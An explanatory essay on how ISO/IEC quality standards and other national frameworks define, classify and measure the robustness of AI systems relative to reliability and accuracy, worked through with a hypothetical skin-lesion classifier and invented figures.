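# Robustness as a quality characteristic of AI systems: definitions in standards, the line between robustness and accuracy, and measurable requirements

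## How quality standards are built and what reliability means in them

In technical standards for artificial intelligence, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct results when its circumstances change. Researchers and salespeople use the word more loosely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly issue information technology standards, treat robustness as one of several dozen named properties that together describe a product's quality. They classify it under reliability, a much older idea in software engineering. Anyone writing a robustness requirement, or checking a supplier's claim to meet one, therefore has to start with a scheme that engineers built for ordinary software and later extended to machine learning.

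A classifier is software that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A hypothetical one sorts photographs of skin lesions into those that a doctor should look at and those that need no referral. It is right 94% of the time on sharp, well-lit photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Robustness concerns how the classifier's accuracy changes when a photograph is blurred or lit only by a yellow lamp.

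### A tree of named properties

SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation) is the series of standards numbered ISO/IEC 25000 to 25099. Quality models are numbered 2501n, measurement formulas 2502n, guidance on requirements 2503n, and guidance on evaluation 2504n. Numbers from 25050 up are for extensions, including those for newer technologies such as AI. So ISO/IEC 25010 is the general quality model for software and other information technology products, ISO/IEC 25023 provides formulas to use with it, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the model to AI systems.

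A quality model is a hierarchy with characteristics at the top level. The current edition of ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists nine: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. ISO/IEC 9126 of 1991, which SQuaRE replaced, had six, according to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), and reliability was already one of them.

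Each characteristic divides into sub-characteristics. Quality measures are formulas for assessing these, and their inputs, called quality measure elements, are things that somebody counts or times. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give an example from product quality. Reliability is the characteristic, maturity is one of its sub-characteristics, and mean time between failures is a measure of maturity, calculated from hours of operation and number of failures. Maturity is the 2011 edition's name for freedom from faults, which the 2023 edition calls "faultlessness".

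### The reliability branch, with numbers

ISO/IEC defines reliability in the 2023 edition as the "capability of a product to perform specified functions under specified conditions for a ...". A product is therefore reliable only relative to the functions, conditions and period that someone has written down, and the less a supplier specifies, the less it commits to. A note to the definition adds that software does not wear out, so its shortfalls come from faults in requirements, design or implementation, or from a change in context.

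The characteristic has four sub-characteristics in the general model:

- Faultlessness is the ability to do the specified work without fault in normal operation.
- Availability is the ability to be up and within reach whenever someone needs the product.
- Fault tolerance is the ability to go on working as intended although something in the hardware or software has gone wrong.
- Recoverability is the ability to get back the affected data and the desired state after an interruption or failure.

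Suppose the skin classifier runs as an online service that is scheduled for 2,000 hours in a quarter and breaks down four times, for 20 hours in all. ISO/IEC (2026), a draft revision of the measurement standard 25023, gives formulas for measuring its reliability. Mean time between failures is operation time divided by the number of failures, here 1,980 / 4 = 495 hours. If the previous quarter had the same operating time but five failures, its mean time between failures was 396 hours. The draft also uses the ratio of the two figures as a measure, here 1.25, and any value above 1 is an improvement. Availability is time provided divided by time scheduled, 1,980 / 2,000 = 0.99. Mean down time is total down time divided by the number of breakdowns, 20 / 4 = 5 hours. Describing reliability takes more than one measure, because a single 20-hour breakdown would leave availability at 0.99 but raise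 the mean time between failures to 1,980 hours.

These figures don't measure whether the classifier's answers are right. The service could run all year without a stop and still mislabel six photographs in every hundred. If each wrong answer counted as a failure, the classifier would fail three times an hour at 50 photographs an hour, and its mean time between failures would drop from 495 hours to 20 minutes. That figure would be unacceptable for a database server, but here it only restates the classifier's 94% accuracy in a less useful unit.

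Fault tolerance does not cover blurred photographs either, because it concerns faults in hardware or software. A note in the draft of 25023 comes closer by relating fault tolerance to maintaining a level of performance when an input violates the product's specified interface. But a blurred photograph in the right file format does not violate the interface unless the specification includes a sharpness requirement.

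### Where machine learning strains the scheme

The introduction to the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes existing frameworks for conventional software as insufficient for AI systems, because such systems can be probabilistic, can rest on noisy or incomplete data and can adapt while in use. A probabilistic system produces its answers from estimated likelihoods, so some wrong answers are part of its normal operation. According to a note in the draft, AI systems, and particularly machine learning systems, do not usually achieve functional correctness (the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision) in all observed circumstances. "Without fault under normal operation" therefore cannot mean the same thing for these systems as it does for conventional software such as a payroll program.

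Kuwajima and Ishikawa trace the problem to the fact that many of the older formulas count functions. A conventional program with 50 functions, two of them incorrect, scores 1 − 2/50 = 0.96 for functional correctness. The skin classifier has, in effect, one function that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and counting functions cannot measure how often it is correct. They propose dividing the one large function into smaller ones by splitting the test data, with help from domain experts. Their example is pedestrian detection, split by type of pedestrian and by weather. For skin photographs, one might split by skin tone, site on the body and lighting.

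In conventional software, a function behaves the same way when its input changes slightly, so a tester can treat it as a single unit. A neural network is highly nonlinear, and a slight change to an input can alter its answer. A correct result on one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the network will handle a nearly identical one correctly. On this view, robustness is more than another item on the list of qualities, because measurements of the others depend on it.

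Kuwajima and colleagues checked 366 measure elements in the SQuaRE standards of the time against four weaknesses of machine learning models: the lack of a requirements specification, a design specification, robustness and transparency. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 pairings, or just over 1%. The problems are unevenly spread, affecting four of the eight elements under functional suitability and four of the 23 under reliability, but none of the 29 under performance efficiency. Most of the scheme therefore still applies, and the problems are largely in measures that require counting correct answers.

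The exact counts are less reliable than the pattern. They reflect the judgement of three engineers at the car-parts maker Denso, who had automated driving in mind, and they include no problems under security. Yet in the paper with Ishikawa from the same year, Kuwajima argues that integrity, a part of security, needs to be extended to cover adversarial examples. These are inputs with added noise that no human would notice and that lead a model to a confident wrong answer.

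The 2026 draft of the measurement standard, 25023, now includes a measure called functional accuracy, which counts test cases rather than functions, as the older formula does. For example, an image classifier that gets 10 of 100 test cases wrong scores 0.9. By that formula, the skin classifier, with 60 errors on 1,000 ordinary photographs, scores 0.94. The draft has no measure for robustness because it follows the general model in 25010, which does not include robustness as a sub-characteristic. ISO/IEC adds robustness only in 25059, as a fifth sub-characteristic of reliability, and defines it as maintaining a system's functional correctness "under any circumstances".

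### No pass mark

Users of the standards have to decide for themselves whether 0.94 or 495 hours is good enough. The ISO/IEC 25023 draft states in its scope that it gives no ranges of values for grades of compliance, because these depend on the kind of software, how much harm its failure could do and what its users need. The closest thing to a threshold is a remark that accuracy above 0.9 generally counts as high, "depending on context". A program that tells some people they don't need to see a doctor might well need more than 0.9.

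A developer has to set the target, or a buyer and a supplier have to agree on one in a contract. The draft suggests interpreting a value by comparing it with a stated requirement, with a similar product, or with the same product at other times. It also warns that every value depends on the quality and extent of the testing. A supplier who tests the skin classifier only on sharp photographs will report a better figure than one who includes the photographs patients actually send in, even though both use the formula correctly.

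An evaluation that conforms to the draft has to select its characteristics from 25010, but the evaluator may adapt or leave out the recommended measures with a justification. A buyer who reads "evaluated according to SQuaRE" therefore knows the evaluation's vocabulary and method, but still needs to ask which measures the evaluator used, on what data, and against what threshold.

### Who writes the texts and how binding they are

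ISO and IEC run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, which works through subcommittees. SC 7, for software and systems engineering, wrote 25010 and the draft of 25023. SC 42, for artificial intelligence, is responsible for 25059. SC 42 was created in 2017, and ISO lists the American standards institute ANSI as its secretariat. The members of these committees are national standards bodies, one per country. Individual experts draft the standards in working groups, where they act in their own right and not as delegates, according to ISO's guide to voting. The national bodies then comment and vote on the drafts.

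Europe has its own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, with a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The draft of 25059 went through ISO and CEN in parallel, so one text can become both an international and a European standard. CEN's members have to adopt any standard designated EN. Some European standards also gain a legal role as harmonised standards.

A document's title shows the level of agreement behind it. The table follows the rules in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for committees.

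| Document | Purpose | May it contain requirements? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | Information, such as survey results or the state of the art | No, and no recommendations either | Simple majority of the committee members voting |
| Technical specification (TS) | A subject still in development, or one without enough agreement for a standard | Yes | Two-thirds of the committee members voting |
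| Draft international standard (DIS) | A full text for comment by all national bodies over 12 weeks | Yes, but they can still change | Two-thirds of the committee members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| International Standard | The published text | Yes | A second vote, on a final draft and with the same majorities, if the committee made technical changes after the first |

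These differences matter in practice because people cite all four as "the ISO standard". The second edition of 25059, for example, is still a draft. National bodies voted on it between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and the European version is listed for publication in July 2027. A notice on the draft's cover prohibits calling it an International Standard before publication. The first edition, from 2023, remains the published text until the new edition replaces it. The draft of 25023 is likewise a proposed revision of the 2016 edition.

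Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021) defines the verbs used in standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformance must follow without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. A standard by itself obliges no one to follow it, though a law or contract that refers to it can.

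Part 2 also restricts the requirements a committee may write with "shall". Each criterion must be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong". Where possible, it should concern performance rather than construction, so a standard for tables should set tests of stability and strength instead of requiring four wooden legs. A committee may not specify a product's reliability at all if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. This rule does not apply to the words "under any circumstances" in the definition of robustness, because definitions contain no "shall". It would apply if a committee tried to turn those words into a requirement, and no test of the skin classifier, however long, could cover every circumstance in which someone might photograph a mole.

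## How ISO/IEC standards define robustness under reliability

The words "under any circumstances" are fairly new. For decades software engineers used a narrower definition, which is still in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017), the joint vocabulary of systems and software engineering. It defines robustness as the degree to which software or hardware keeps working correctly when it meets "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The newer definitions are hard to apply, mainly because they don't specify what kinds of problems a system should withstand.

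### From invalid inputs to any circumstances

Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, traces the older definition back to at least 1990 and compares it with how lawyers used the word in court. The case concerned Horizon, the British Post Office's transaction system. Prosecutors had relied on its records in fraud cases against the people who ran local branches. The Post Office's barrister called Horizon robust, meaning that it "works well in the overwhelming majority of cases" and has controls for the rest. Ladkin objects that this is closer to what engineers call reliability.

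In the vocabulary's sense, robust software copes with invalid input, which Ladkin distinguishes from mistaken input. If a nurse measures a temperature of 38°C and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid. An entry of −30, or a word where the program requires a number, is invalid. Programmers have mature techniques for guaranteeing that a program never breaks down on invalid input. A program can therefore be perfectly robust in this sense and still process valid transactions incorrectly.

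Ladkin also argues that "stressful environmental conditions" hardly apply to software. Heat can stop a computer, but it doesn't change the sum of 2 and 3. The skin classifier's surroundings, however, affect it through the photograph. A yellow lamp changes the pixels the program works on, but not its logic. The photograph is still valid input, with the right format and a mole in the middle. On Ladkin's reading, the older definition would therefore miss both the blurred photograph and the yellow one.

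ISO/IEC's first AI texts broadened the concept of robustness. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness, describes a robust classification system as one that consistently classifies both known inputs and inputs within a certain range of them. A tester could use this definition once someone had set the range.

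ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1, drops the range from the previous year's definition and defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance ...". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure. The report later describes robustness properties more narrowly, as the degree to which a system performs with atypical data compared with the data expected in typical operation. The AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), numbered 22989, also uses the phrase "level of performance", and its definition was the starting point for the one in 25059.

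The ISO/IEC definition of robustness replaced "ability" with "degree", which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that robustness has to be measurable. An older definition also used "degree", and Ladkin concludes from this that we can properly answer "to what degree is this system robust?" but not "is this system robust?"

### Performance or functional correctness

The draft of 25059 that went to a vote in July 2022, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), used "level of performance" in its definition of robustness but "level of functional correctness" in its explanatory clause 5.5. The published edition of June 2023, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), uses "functional correctness" in both places and no longer credits the definition to 22989. European standards bodies adopted that edition unchanged in August 2024, as CEN's *Software engineering* (2024) records.

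The draft second edition, whose European text is CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), repeats the 2023 definition word for word. Its main changes are a quality model for AI services, a new entry for environmental sustainability, and alignment with the revised general models. ISO's *Software engineering* page lists the draft as under development, so comments from national bodies could still change the definition.

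Clause 5.4 of the 2023 edition refers to Annex C for why it prefers "functional correctness", and arc42, a reference site for software architects, quotes the explanation from the final draft. In software engineering, "performance" typically means a program's speed and efficiency, which SQuaRE already covers under performance efficiency. In AI, it typically means how well a system does its intended task. If the skin classifier took 30 seconds per photograph instead of two on a busy day, but remained as accurate as ever, a buyer could have called that a robustness failure under the 2022 wording. The 2023 wording makes it a matter of time behaviour, which is part of performance efficiency.

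*ISO 25059*, an online guide to the standard, still gives the old definition, "level of performance". The 2023 edition of the standard adopts the terms of 22989 in addition to its own, so a reader who follows the reference finds two definitions of the same word. A contract that relies on the definition should quote it in full and give the edition, because the standard's number alone doesn't identify which wording the parties meant.

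### Where robustness sits, and what it covers

Table 1 of the draft second edition sets out the whole product quality model. Here it is with the AI-specific additions in a column of their own:

| Characteristic | Sub-characteristics from the general model | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional completeness, functional correctness (modified for AI), functional appropriateness | Functional adaptability |
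| Performance efficiency | Time behaviour, resource utilization, capacity | Environmental sustainability |
| Compatibility | Co-existence, interoperability | |
| Interaction capability | Appropriateness recognisability, learnability, operability, user error protection, user engagement, inclusivity, user assistance, self-descriptiveness | User controllability, transparency |
| Reliability | Faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability | Robustness |
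| Security | Confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity, resistance | Intervenability |
| Maintainability | Modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability | |
| Flexibility | Testability, adaptability, scalability, installability, replaceability | |
| Safety | Operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning, safe integration | |

(Testability is probably in the wrong row of the draft. The general model has it under maintainability.)

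Clause 5.5 of the 2023 edition gives some content to "any circumstances". It has four entries, and the first covers four kinds of input:

- Unseen inputs are ones that the training data did not include, such as photographs from a phone released after the classifier was trained.
- Biased inputs are skewed in some way, as when a clinic sends in only its most worrying cases.
- Adversarial inputs are ones that somebody has altered to cause a wrong answer.
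- Invalid inputs are ones the system should never have received, such as a scanned letter or a photograph of a dog.

The next entry is external interference, for example electrical noise that disturbs the camera. The two entries after it are harder to use. One is "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability", which the 2022 draft had as "harsh environmental conditions". Generalization and resilience are properties of a system, so a tester cannot expose a classifier to them as they could to blur. Without "harsh", the entry also covers conditions that aren't difficult. The other entry consists of attributes related to the proper operation of the system as its developers intended.

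Invalid inputs raise a different problem. A system can maintain a level of functional correctness only if there is a correct result to give, and neither "refer" nor "no referral" is correct for a photograph of a dog. Whoever writes the specification has to add a third response, which is to reject the picture and ask for another. Without it, a tester can't score the classifier on invalid inputs.

### Specified conditions against any circumstances

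Reliability covers specified functions under specified conditions, so it is odd that robustness, which covers any circumstances, is part of it. Suppose the classifier is specified for sharp photographs taken in daylight, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 80% under a yellow lamp. The drop counts against robustness but not against reliability, because nobody specified lamplight. Yet if robustness is part of reliability, the drop should count against reliability too.

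Much of this conflict comes from reading "specified" conditions as "ordinary" ones. Fault tolerance and recoverability already deal with abnormal conditions, and both were part of reliability before robustness was added. Of the four older sub-characteristics, only faultlessness mentions "normal operation" in its definition. A specification can list bad conditions as well as good ones, and if the buyer's specification includes lamplight, the drop to 80% counts against both robustness and reliability.

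The word "any" remains a problem, since no specification can list every circumstance. The word "degree" helps because it lets us read the definition as the top of a scale, with real systems somewhere below it. But a system can fall short in two ways, by maintaining its accuracy in fewer circumstances or by losing more accuracy in each. Suppose version A of the classifier is right on 92% of blurred photographs and 60% of lamplit ones, and version B is right on 80% of both. The definition gives no way to rank them. A clinic whose patients take most of their photographs in the evening would want B, and one whose patients have good light but unsteady hands would want A.

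ISO/IEC uses narrower phrases when describing methods. In 24029-2, the standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) cites 25059 for placing robustness under reliability, but describes the task as maintaining performance "under varying conditions". In the draft of 24029-3, ISO/IEC narrows the phrase again, to "locally varying conditions", when describing what formal methods can demonstrate. I would not usually read much into small differences of wording between committee texts, but these both suggest that nobody has a method for demonstrating robustness under "any" conditions.

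### Which of the two terms is wider

ISO/IEC documents also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness part of reliability. Wang and colleagues read TR 24028 and a 2021 draft of 22989 as treating robustness as the broader term, which includes resilience, reliability and possibly other properties. They conclude that researchers do not yet fully understand how robustness, resilience and reliability relate.

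The two odd entries in clause 5.5 probably come from this older view. In Wang and colleagues' summary of TR 24028, robustness encompasses resilience, reliability and other attributes related to the system's proper operation as its developers intended. ISO/IEC 25059 splits nearly the same words across two bullet points in a list of circumstances, so reliability appears in the description of its own sub-characteristic.

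Robustness covers more conditions than reliability, because "any circumstances" includes the specified ones and all the others. Reliability covers more properties, because it includes whether the service is up, how it behaves when a disk fails, how quickly it recovers and whether its answers stay correct. A quality model classifies properties, so it makes sense for reliability to be the parent of robustness.

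The change from "performance" to "functional correctness" strengthens the case for that arrangement. The definition in TR 24029-1, with its note about hardware failure, could count a 20-hour outage as a loss of robustness, and robustness would then include availability and most of fault tolerance. In the 2023 definition, robustness concerns the answers the system gives while it is running, so an outage affects availability instead.

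Robustness does not include reliability, because a system can be robust without being reliable. For example, a classifier that is right on 60% of photographs in daylight, in lamplight and through a smeared lens maintains its level of functional correctness very well, but it is useless for deciding who should see a doctor.

### Overlaps with neighbouring properties

The boundary between robustness and fault tolerance is the least settled. Wang and colleagues suggest that fault tolerance concerns problems inside the system and robustness concerns disturbances from outside, especially in the input data. But they also cite researchers who count a model's own errors under robustness. Internal and external causes are also hard to separate in a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes deep networks as having "built-in malfunctions", which adversarial examples reveal. Similarly, a wrong answer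 under a yellow lamp depends on both the lamp and a network whose training didn't cover such lighting. If that gap in the training is a software fault, every robustness failure is also a fault tolerance failure.

A more workable rule is to classify a failure by what changed just before the answers got worse. It belongs under robustness if the photograph changed, and under fault tolerance if a memory chip failed. The tester can control both of these triggers, whereas people could argue at length about whether a gap in training is a "fault".

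Recoverability is easier to separate from robustness, because it applies only when a system has lost data or its proper state. A classifier that returns to 94% when someone switches off the yellow lamp has not recovered in this sense, since its state never changed. But if a system learns from the photographs it receives, a month of bad pictures could make it perform worse even in good light, and restoring the earlier version would then be a matter of recoverability.

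Functional adaptability is the ability of a system to adjust to a changing environment. ISO/IEC's 2023 edition gives the example of a system that switches between classification models according to events around it. A skin classifier could do this by detecting lamplight and handing the photograph to a model trained on lamplit pictures. If its accuracy then stays at 94%, the system is robust to lamplight because it is adaptable. Adaptability is one way to achieve robustness, so a supplier shouldn't present the same test result as evidence of two separate merits. According to the same clause, adaptation can also reinforce a system's earlier uncertain decisions and make bad outcomes more likely.

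Robustness and resistance overlap in the texts of the standards. The general model places resistance under security, where it concerns keeping a product operating during an attack, but Clause 5.5 lists adversarial inputs under robustness. Wang and colleagues found that standards try to keep robustness and security apart, while researchers often treat them as the same thing. Yet security also covers threats unrelated to robustness, such as theft of the model. A requirement for handling an altered photograph can reasonably put the loss of accuracy under robustness and the attacker's means and access under resistance.

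Applied to the skin classifier, these distinctions give the following assignments:

| What happens | Heading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets a sharp, well-lit photograph wrong | Functional correctness | This is one of the expected 6% of errors, and no circumstance has changed |
| Accuracy falls from 94% to 80% under a yellow lamp | Robustness | The input changed and the answers got worse |
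| Someone adds faint noise so that a suspicious mole passes as harmless | Robustness and resistance | The input changed, and an attacker changed it |
| A scanned letter gets "no referral" instead of a request for a photograph | Robustness | The input is invalid, provided the specification defines the right response |
| A memory chip fails and the answers become erratic | Fault tolerance | The machine changed and the photographs did not |
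| The service is down for 20 hours | Availability | There are no answers to judge |
| The service restarts without the photographs patients sent that morning | Recoverability | The data did not come back |
| The classifier learns from its own doubtful decisions and gets worse in good light | Functional adaptability | The system changed itself for the worse |
| Answers take 30 seconds instead of two | Time behaviour | The answers are late but as correct as before |

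Some events belong in two rows. If a malformed file crashes the whole service, the classifier has failed on an invalid input, and the service has also become unavailable for every other patient.

### The case for keeping it under reliability

Wang and colleagues defend the placement by arguing that the function of an AI system is hard to specify because such systems are uncertain and complex. The purpose of reliability requirements also supports the placement. These requirements exist because buyers want to know whether a product will keep doing its job after delivery. Conventional software mostly stops doing its job through crashes, faults and outages, which the four older sub-characteristics cover. Robustness covers the case where a trained classifier stops doing its job while every server runs perfectly, for example because patients have started using a different phone.

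Robustness seems to fit less well under the other characteristics than under reliability. Placing it under functional suitability would put it next to functional correctness, and a supplier could easily pass off one good accuracy figure as covering both. The two need separate entries because there can be a trade-off between them, as ISO/IEC notes in clause 5.4. Placing robustness under security would suggest an attacker, but most blurred photographs are caused by unsteady hands. Safety would suit the skin classifier quite well, but not a program that sorts holiday pictures, which can be just as fragile without endangering anyone.

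Placing robustness under reliability has a drawback. Since reliability depends on specified conditions, a supplier can specify daylight and sharp focus and truthfully report high reliability without having tested robustness. A buyer can use the quality model to check whether a set of requirements is complete, which is one of its stated purposes. If the reliability requirements include figures for uptime and recovery but none for correct answers under changed conditions, they don't cover robustness.

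## How other national and international frameworks place robustness

Other AI frameworks place robustness under reliability, beside accuracy, or at the top level as a separate property. This placement affects what a robustness requirement has to contain. For example, it can determine whether a photograph of a dog counts as a robustness problem.

### Under reliability, up to a boundary

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute, has a catalog for people who develop or audit AI applications. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, place robustness under reliability, as ISO/IEC 25059 does. But they treat reliability as an umbrella term with five risk areas:

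- Standard cases are about wrong answers on regular inputs.
- Robustness is about inputs that are corrupted or manipulated but that the system should still process correctly.
- Intercepting errors is about inputs that the system can't be expected to process correctly, and should therefore detect and stop.
- Uncertainty estimation is about missing or unrealistic statements of confidence.
- Control of dynamics is about decline over time, either because retraining has made the model worse or because the world has changed.

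The catalog defines robustness much more narrowly than ISO/IEC 25059 does. A developer first describes the "application domain", meaning the inputs the system should expect in operation and process correctly. The developer then lists the disturbances that could occur there, such as sensor noise or bad weather, and estimates how often each occurs, how strong it gets and what damage a wrong answer could do. The developer uses these estimates to set an application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the system must still answer correctly. The catalog covers disturbances beyond that boundary under interception instead of robustness.

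For the skin classifier, a developer could measure blur by the number of pixels over which a sharp edge spreads, and set the boundary at six. A wrong answer at four pixels is a robustness failure. At ten pixels the classifier should ask for another picture, and answering "no referral" is an interception failure even if the mole is harmless. The photograph of a dog also belongs under interception, although 25059 places it under robustness. The developer needs to plan a response to every kind of input that the system should intercept, and to set a target error rate and a maximum response time for the detection method.

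Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that the transition from robust behaviour to failure can be gradual. A developer may therefore set different targets for different levels of disturbance, for instance at least 92% accuracy up to three pixels of blur and at least 88% from three to six. The catalog leaves the numbers to the developer but requires a target interval for each type of disturbance, a justification for it, and a test adapted to that disturbance. It also calls for a coverage target, so that the test data doesn't leave parts of the boundary region empty. The simplest check is to divide the region into a grid and see whether each cell contains data. Three bands of blur and four of lighting, for example, would give 12 cells.

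Even a test with good coverage can be misleading if its data is too similar to the training data. The catalog gives the example of a model trained on images rotated by 90°, which can pass a test with the same rotations and still fail at 45°.

The catalog grades the need for protection as low, medium or high for most properties, but it excludes "low" for reliability, on the grounds that if wrong answers did little or no damage, a program that produced random answers would do just as well. Users of the catalog therefore can't skip robustness because their application is harmless.

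The main weakness is that the developer sets the boundary. A supplier who sets it at two pixels of blur could report excellent robustness while the classifier rejects half of patients' photographs. The catalog requires the boundary to follow from the risk assessment, so an auditor can challenge one that the assessment doesn't support. A buyer should also ask what share of real photographs falls outside the boundary.

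### A reliability project that leaves robustness out

India has proposed an international document on the reliability of AI systems. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the country's national standards body, SC 42 registered the proposal as a preliminary work item in April 2024 and resolved that October to hold a ballot on it as a technical specification. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026), numbered 25570, has the same title and scope as the proposal and reached the working draft stage in May 2026.

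The outline that ISO/IEC experts discussed in August 2024 cites ISO/IEC 25059 but excludes robustness, factual correctness, fairness, safety and security from reliability assessment. In the outline, reliability assessment estimates how likely a system is to run without failure for a given time under stated conditions, by fitting statistical models to records of past failures.

For example, a rule engine in a banking product had passed extensive testing, but its probability of running for an hour without failure was 10⁻⁸, which at a constant failure rate means a failure about every three minutes. The developers then aimed for an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure. According to the model, they needed to fix 45 more potential failures to reach that target.

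The skin classifier, with 495 hours between failures, would easily meet that target. At a constant failure rate, its chance of running for 24 hours without failure is e^(−24/495), or about 95%. This figure would stay the same even if every patient photographed their moles by lamplight and the classifier's accuracy collapsed.

However, the outline isn't consistent about this. In one of its sample cases, an AI assistant proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings, and the outline treats this as a reliability failure. If a clinic likewise logged every wrong referral decision as a failure, the classifier's mean time between failures would again be 20 minutes instead of 495 hours. A requirement based on this approach therefore has to define "failure" before it sets a number.

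### Beside accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. It places accuracy and robustness side by side under that heading.

NIST takes its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true, and a system is robust if it can maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The difference between "a variety of" and "any" matters to a tester, because a supplier who tries three kinds of lamp has arguably covered a variety of circumstances. With either wording, whoever writes the requirement has to list the circumstances. The TS 5723 definition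 also keeps the phrase "level of performance", which ISO/IEC dropped from 25059.

NIST then extends robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people, so the kind of error matters. Suppose two versions of the skin classifier each get 200 of 1,000 lamplit photographs wrong. The first sends 150 people to the doctor needlessly and misses 50 suspicious moles, while the second sends 50 people needlessly and misses 150 moles. Both are 80% accurate, so they look equally robust under a requirement that covers only functional correctness. Under NIST's description the first is clearly better, and a requirement based on that description should limit missed moles separately.

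NIST places accuracy and robustness side by side, which makes a conflict between them harder to overlook, and it notes that the two can be in tension. But it doesn't separate them clearly, because it uses "robustness or generalizability" as a single term and also expects measures of accuracy to demonstrate that results generalise beyond the training conditions. A test on photographs from a clinic that supplied no training data could therefore count as a test of either property.

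NIST says that accuracy figures should always come with a realistic test set, representative of expected use, and details of the test method, but it gives no matching instruction for robustness. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It discusses adversarial examples under another characteristic, "secure and resilient".

NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes would not affect the definition of robustness, but NIST could revise other parts too.

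Europe's AI Act also pairs robustness with accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a planned European standard, prEN 18229-2, that covers both in a single part.

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) calls the property closest to robustness the "stability of trained models" and lists it alongside their "correctness". A model is correct if it works as intended on the developer's data, including the test data, and stable if it behaves as expected on inputs outside that data, such as those altered by natural or adversarial noise.

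AIST therefore distinguishes data the developer has from data the developer lacks, whereas the ISO/IEC definition depends on a change of circumstances. AIST would count a sharp, well-lit photograph that a patient takes tomorrow under stability, although nothing about it is unusual. "Stability" also has a narrower technical meaning, that the output doesn't change under a specified change to the input, so a contract that uses the word should define it.

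The guideline lists nine internal qualities, including correctness and stability. Of the other seven, five concern the analysis of the problem and the data, one the reliability of the conventional software around the model, and one upkeep in operation. Reliability is therefore separate from stability and has little to do with the model's answers.

This arrangement allows requirements to cover the data as well as the model. AIST's example is snow, which falls on one or two days a year in Tokyo. The developer of a self-driving car that has to recognise traffic lights may need far more snowy images than would naturally occur in the data. But in a program that forecasts a shop's sales, giving snowy days the same extra weight could make the average forecast worse.

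The guideline also links its internal qualities to the harm a system could do. To maintain a system in operation, developers at the lowest level must plan how they would respond to a marked deterioration. At the next level, they must also monitor the system and, if they retrain it offline, repeat the original tests before each update. The third edition leaves open what the highest safety levels should add, although buyers would most want guidance on those levels.

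AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese in December 2023. A draft guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2025) updates the list of qualities. The guide still lists stability alongside correctness, now renamed "accuracy", and adds continuous monitoring as a separate quality.

### As a property of its own

In part 1 of DIN SPEC 92001, the German Institute for Standardization (DIN) names three pillars of AI quality: functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. A supplier who follows this scheme can't present a good accuracy figure as evidence of robustness, because the two belong to different pillars. None of the pillars is called reliability, so a buyer who also cares about uptime and recovery should specify them separately.

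Part 2 deals only with robustness and, according to DIN's *Robust AI*, contains 53 technical requirements sorted by priority. It divides robustness by the cause of the disturbance. Adversarial robustness concerns disturbances that someone has mathematically optimised to make the system fail, while corruption robustness concerns those that occur naturally, such as noise in a signal. The table of contents of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the same steps for both: setting the context and criteria, analysing the threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, evaluating robustness, and reducing the risk.

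For the skin classifier, this would mean one set of requirements for smeared lenses and another for noise designed to hide a suspicious mole. Separating them is useful because a clinic can count how many of its photographs come from smeared lenses, but can learn little from past photographs about whether anyone will attack the system next year. ISO/IEC 25059 puts both in one list of circumstances, so a supplier could easily test the smeared lenses and leave out the attacks.

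The document has less authority than a full DIN standard. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI at work* that a DIN SPEC requires consensus only among its authors, though it can lead to a full standard. The participants included Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary and several universities, and they finished in 18 months. Stephan Hinze, who initiated the project as managing director of the company neurocat, said it could help make AI software more resistant to "all conceivable disruptive processes". Like "any circumstances", that phrase is too broad to test.

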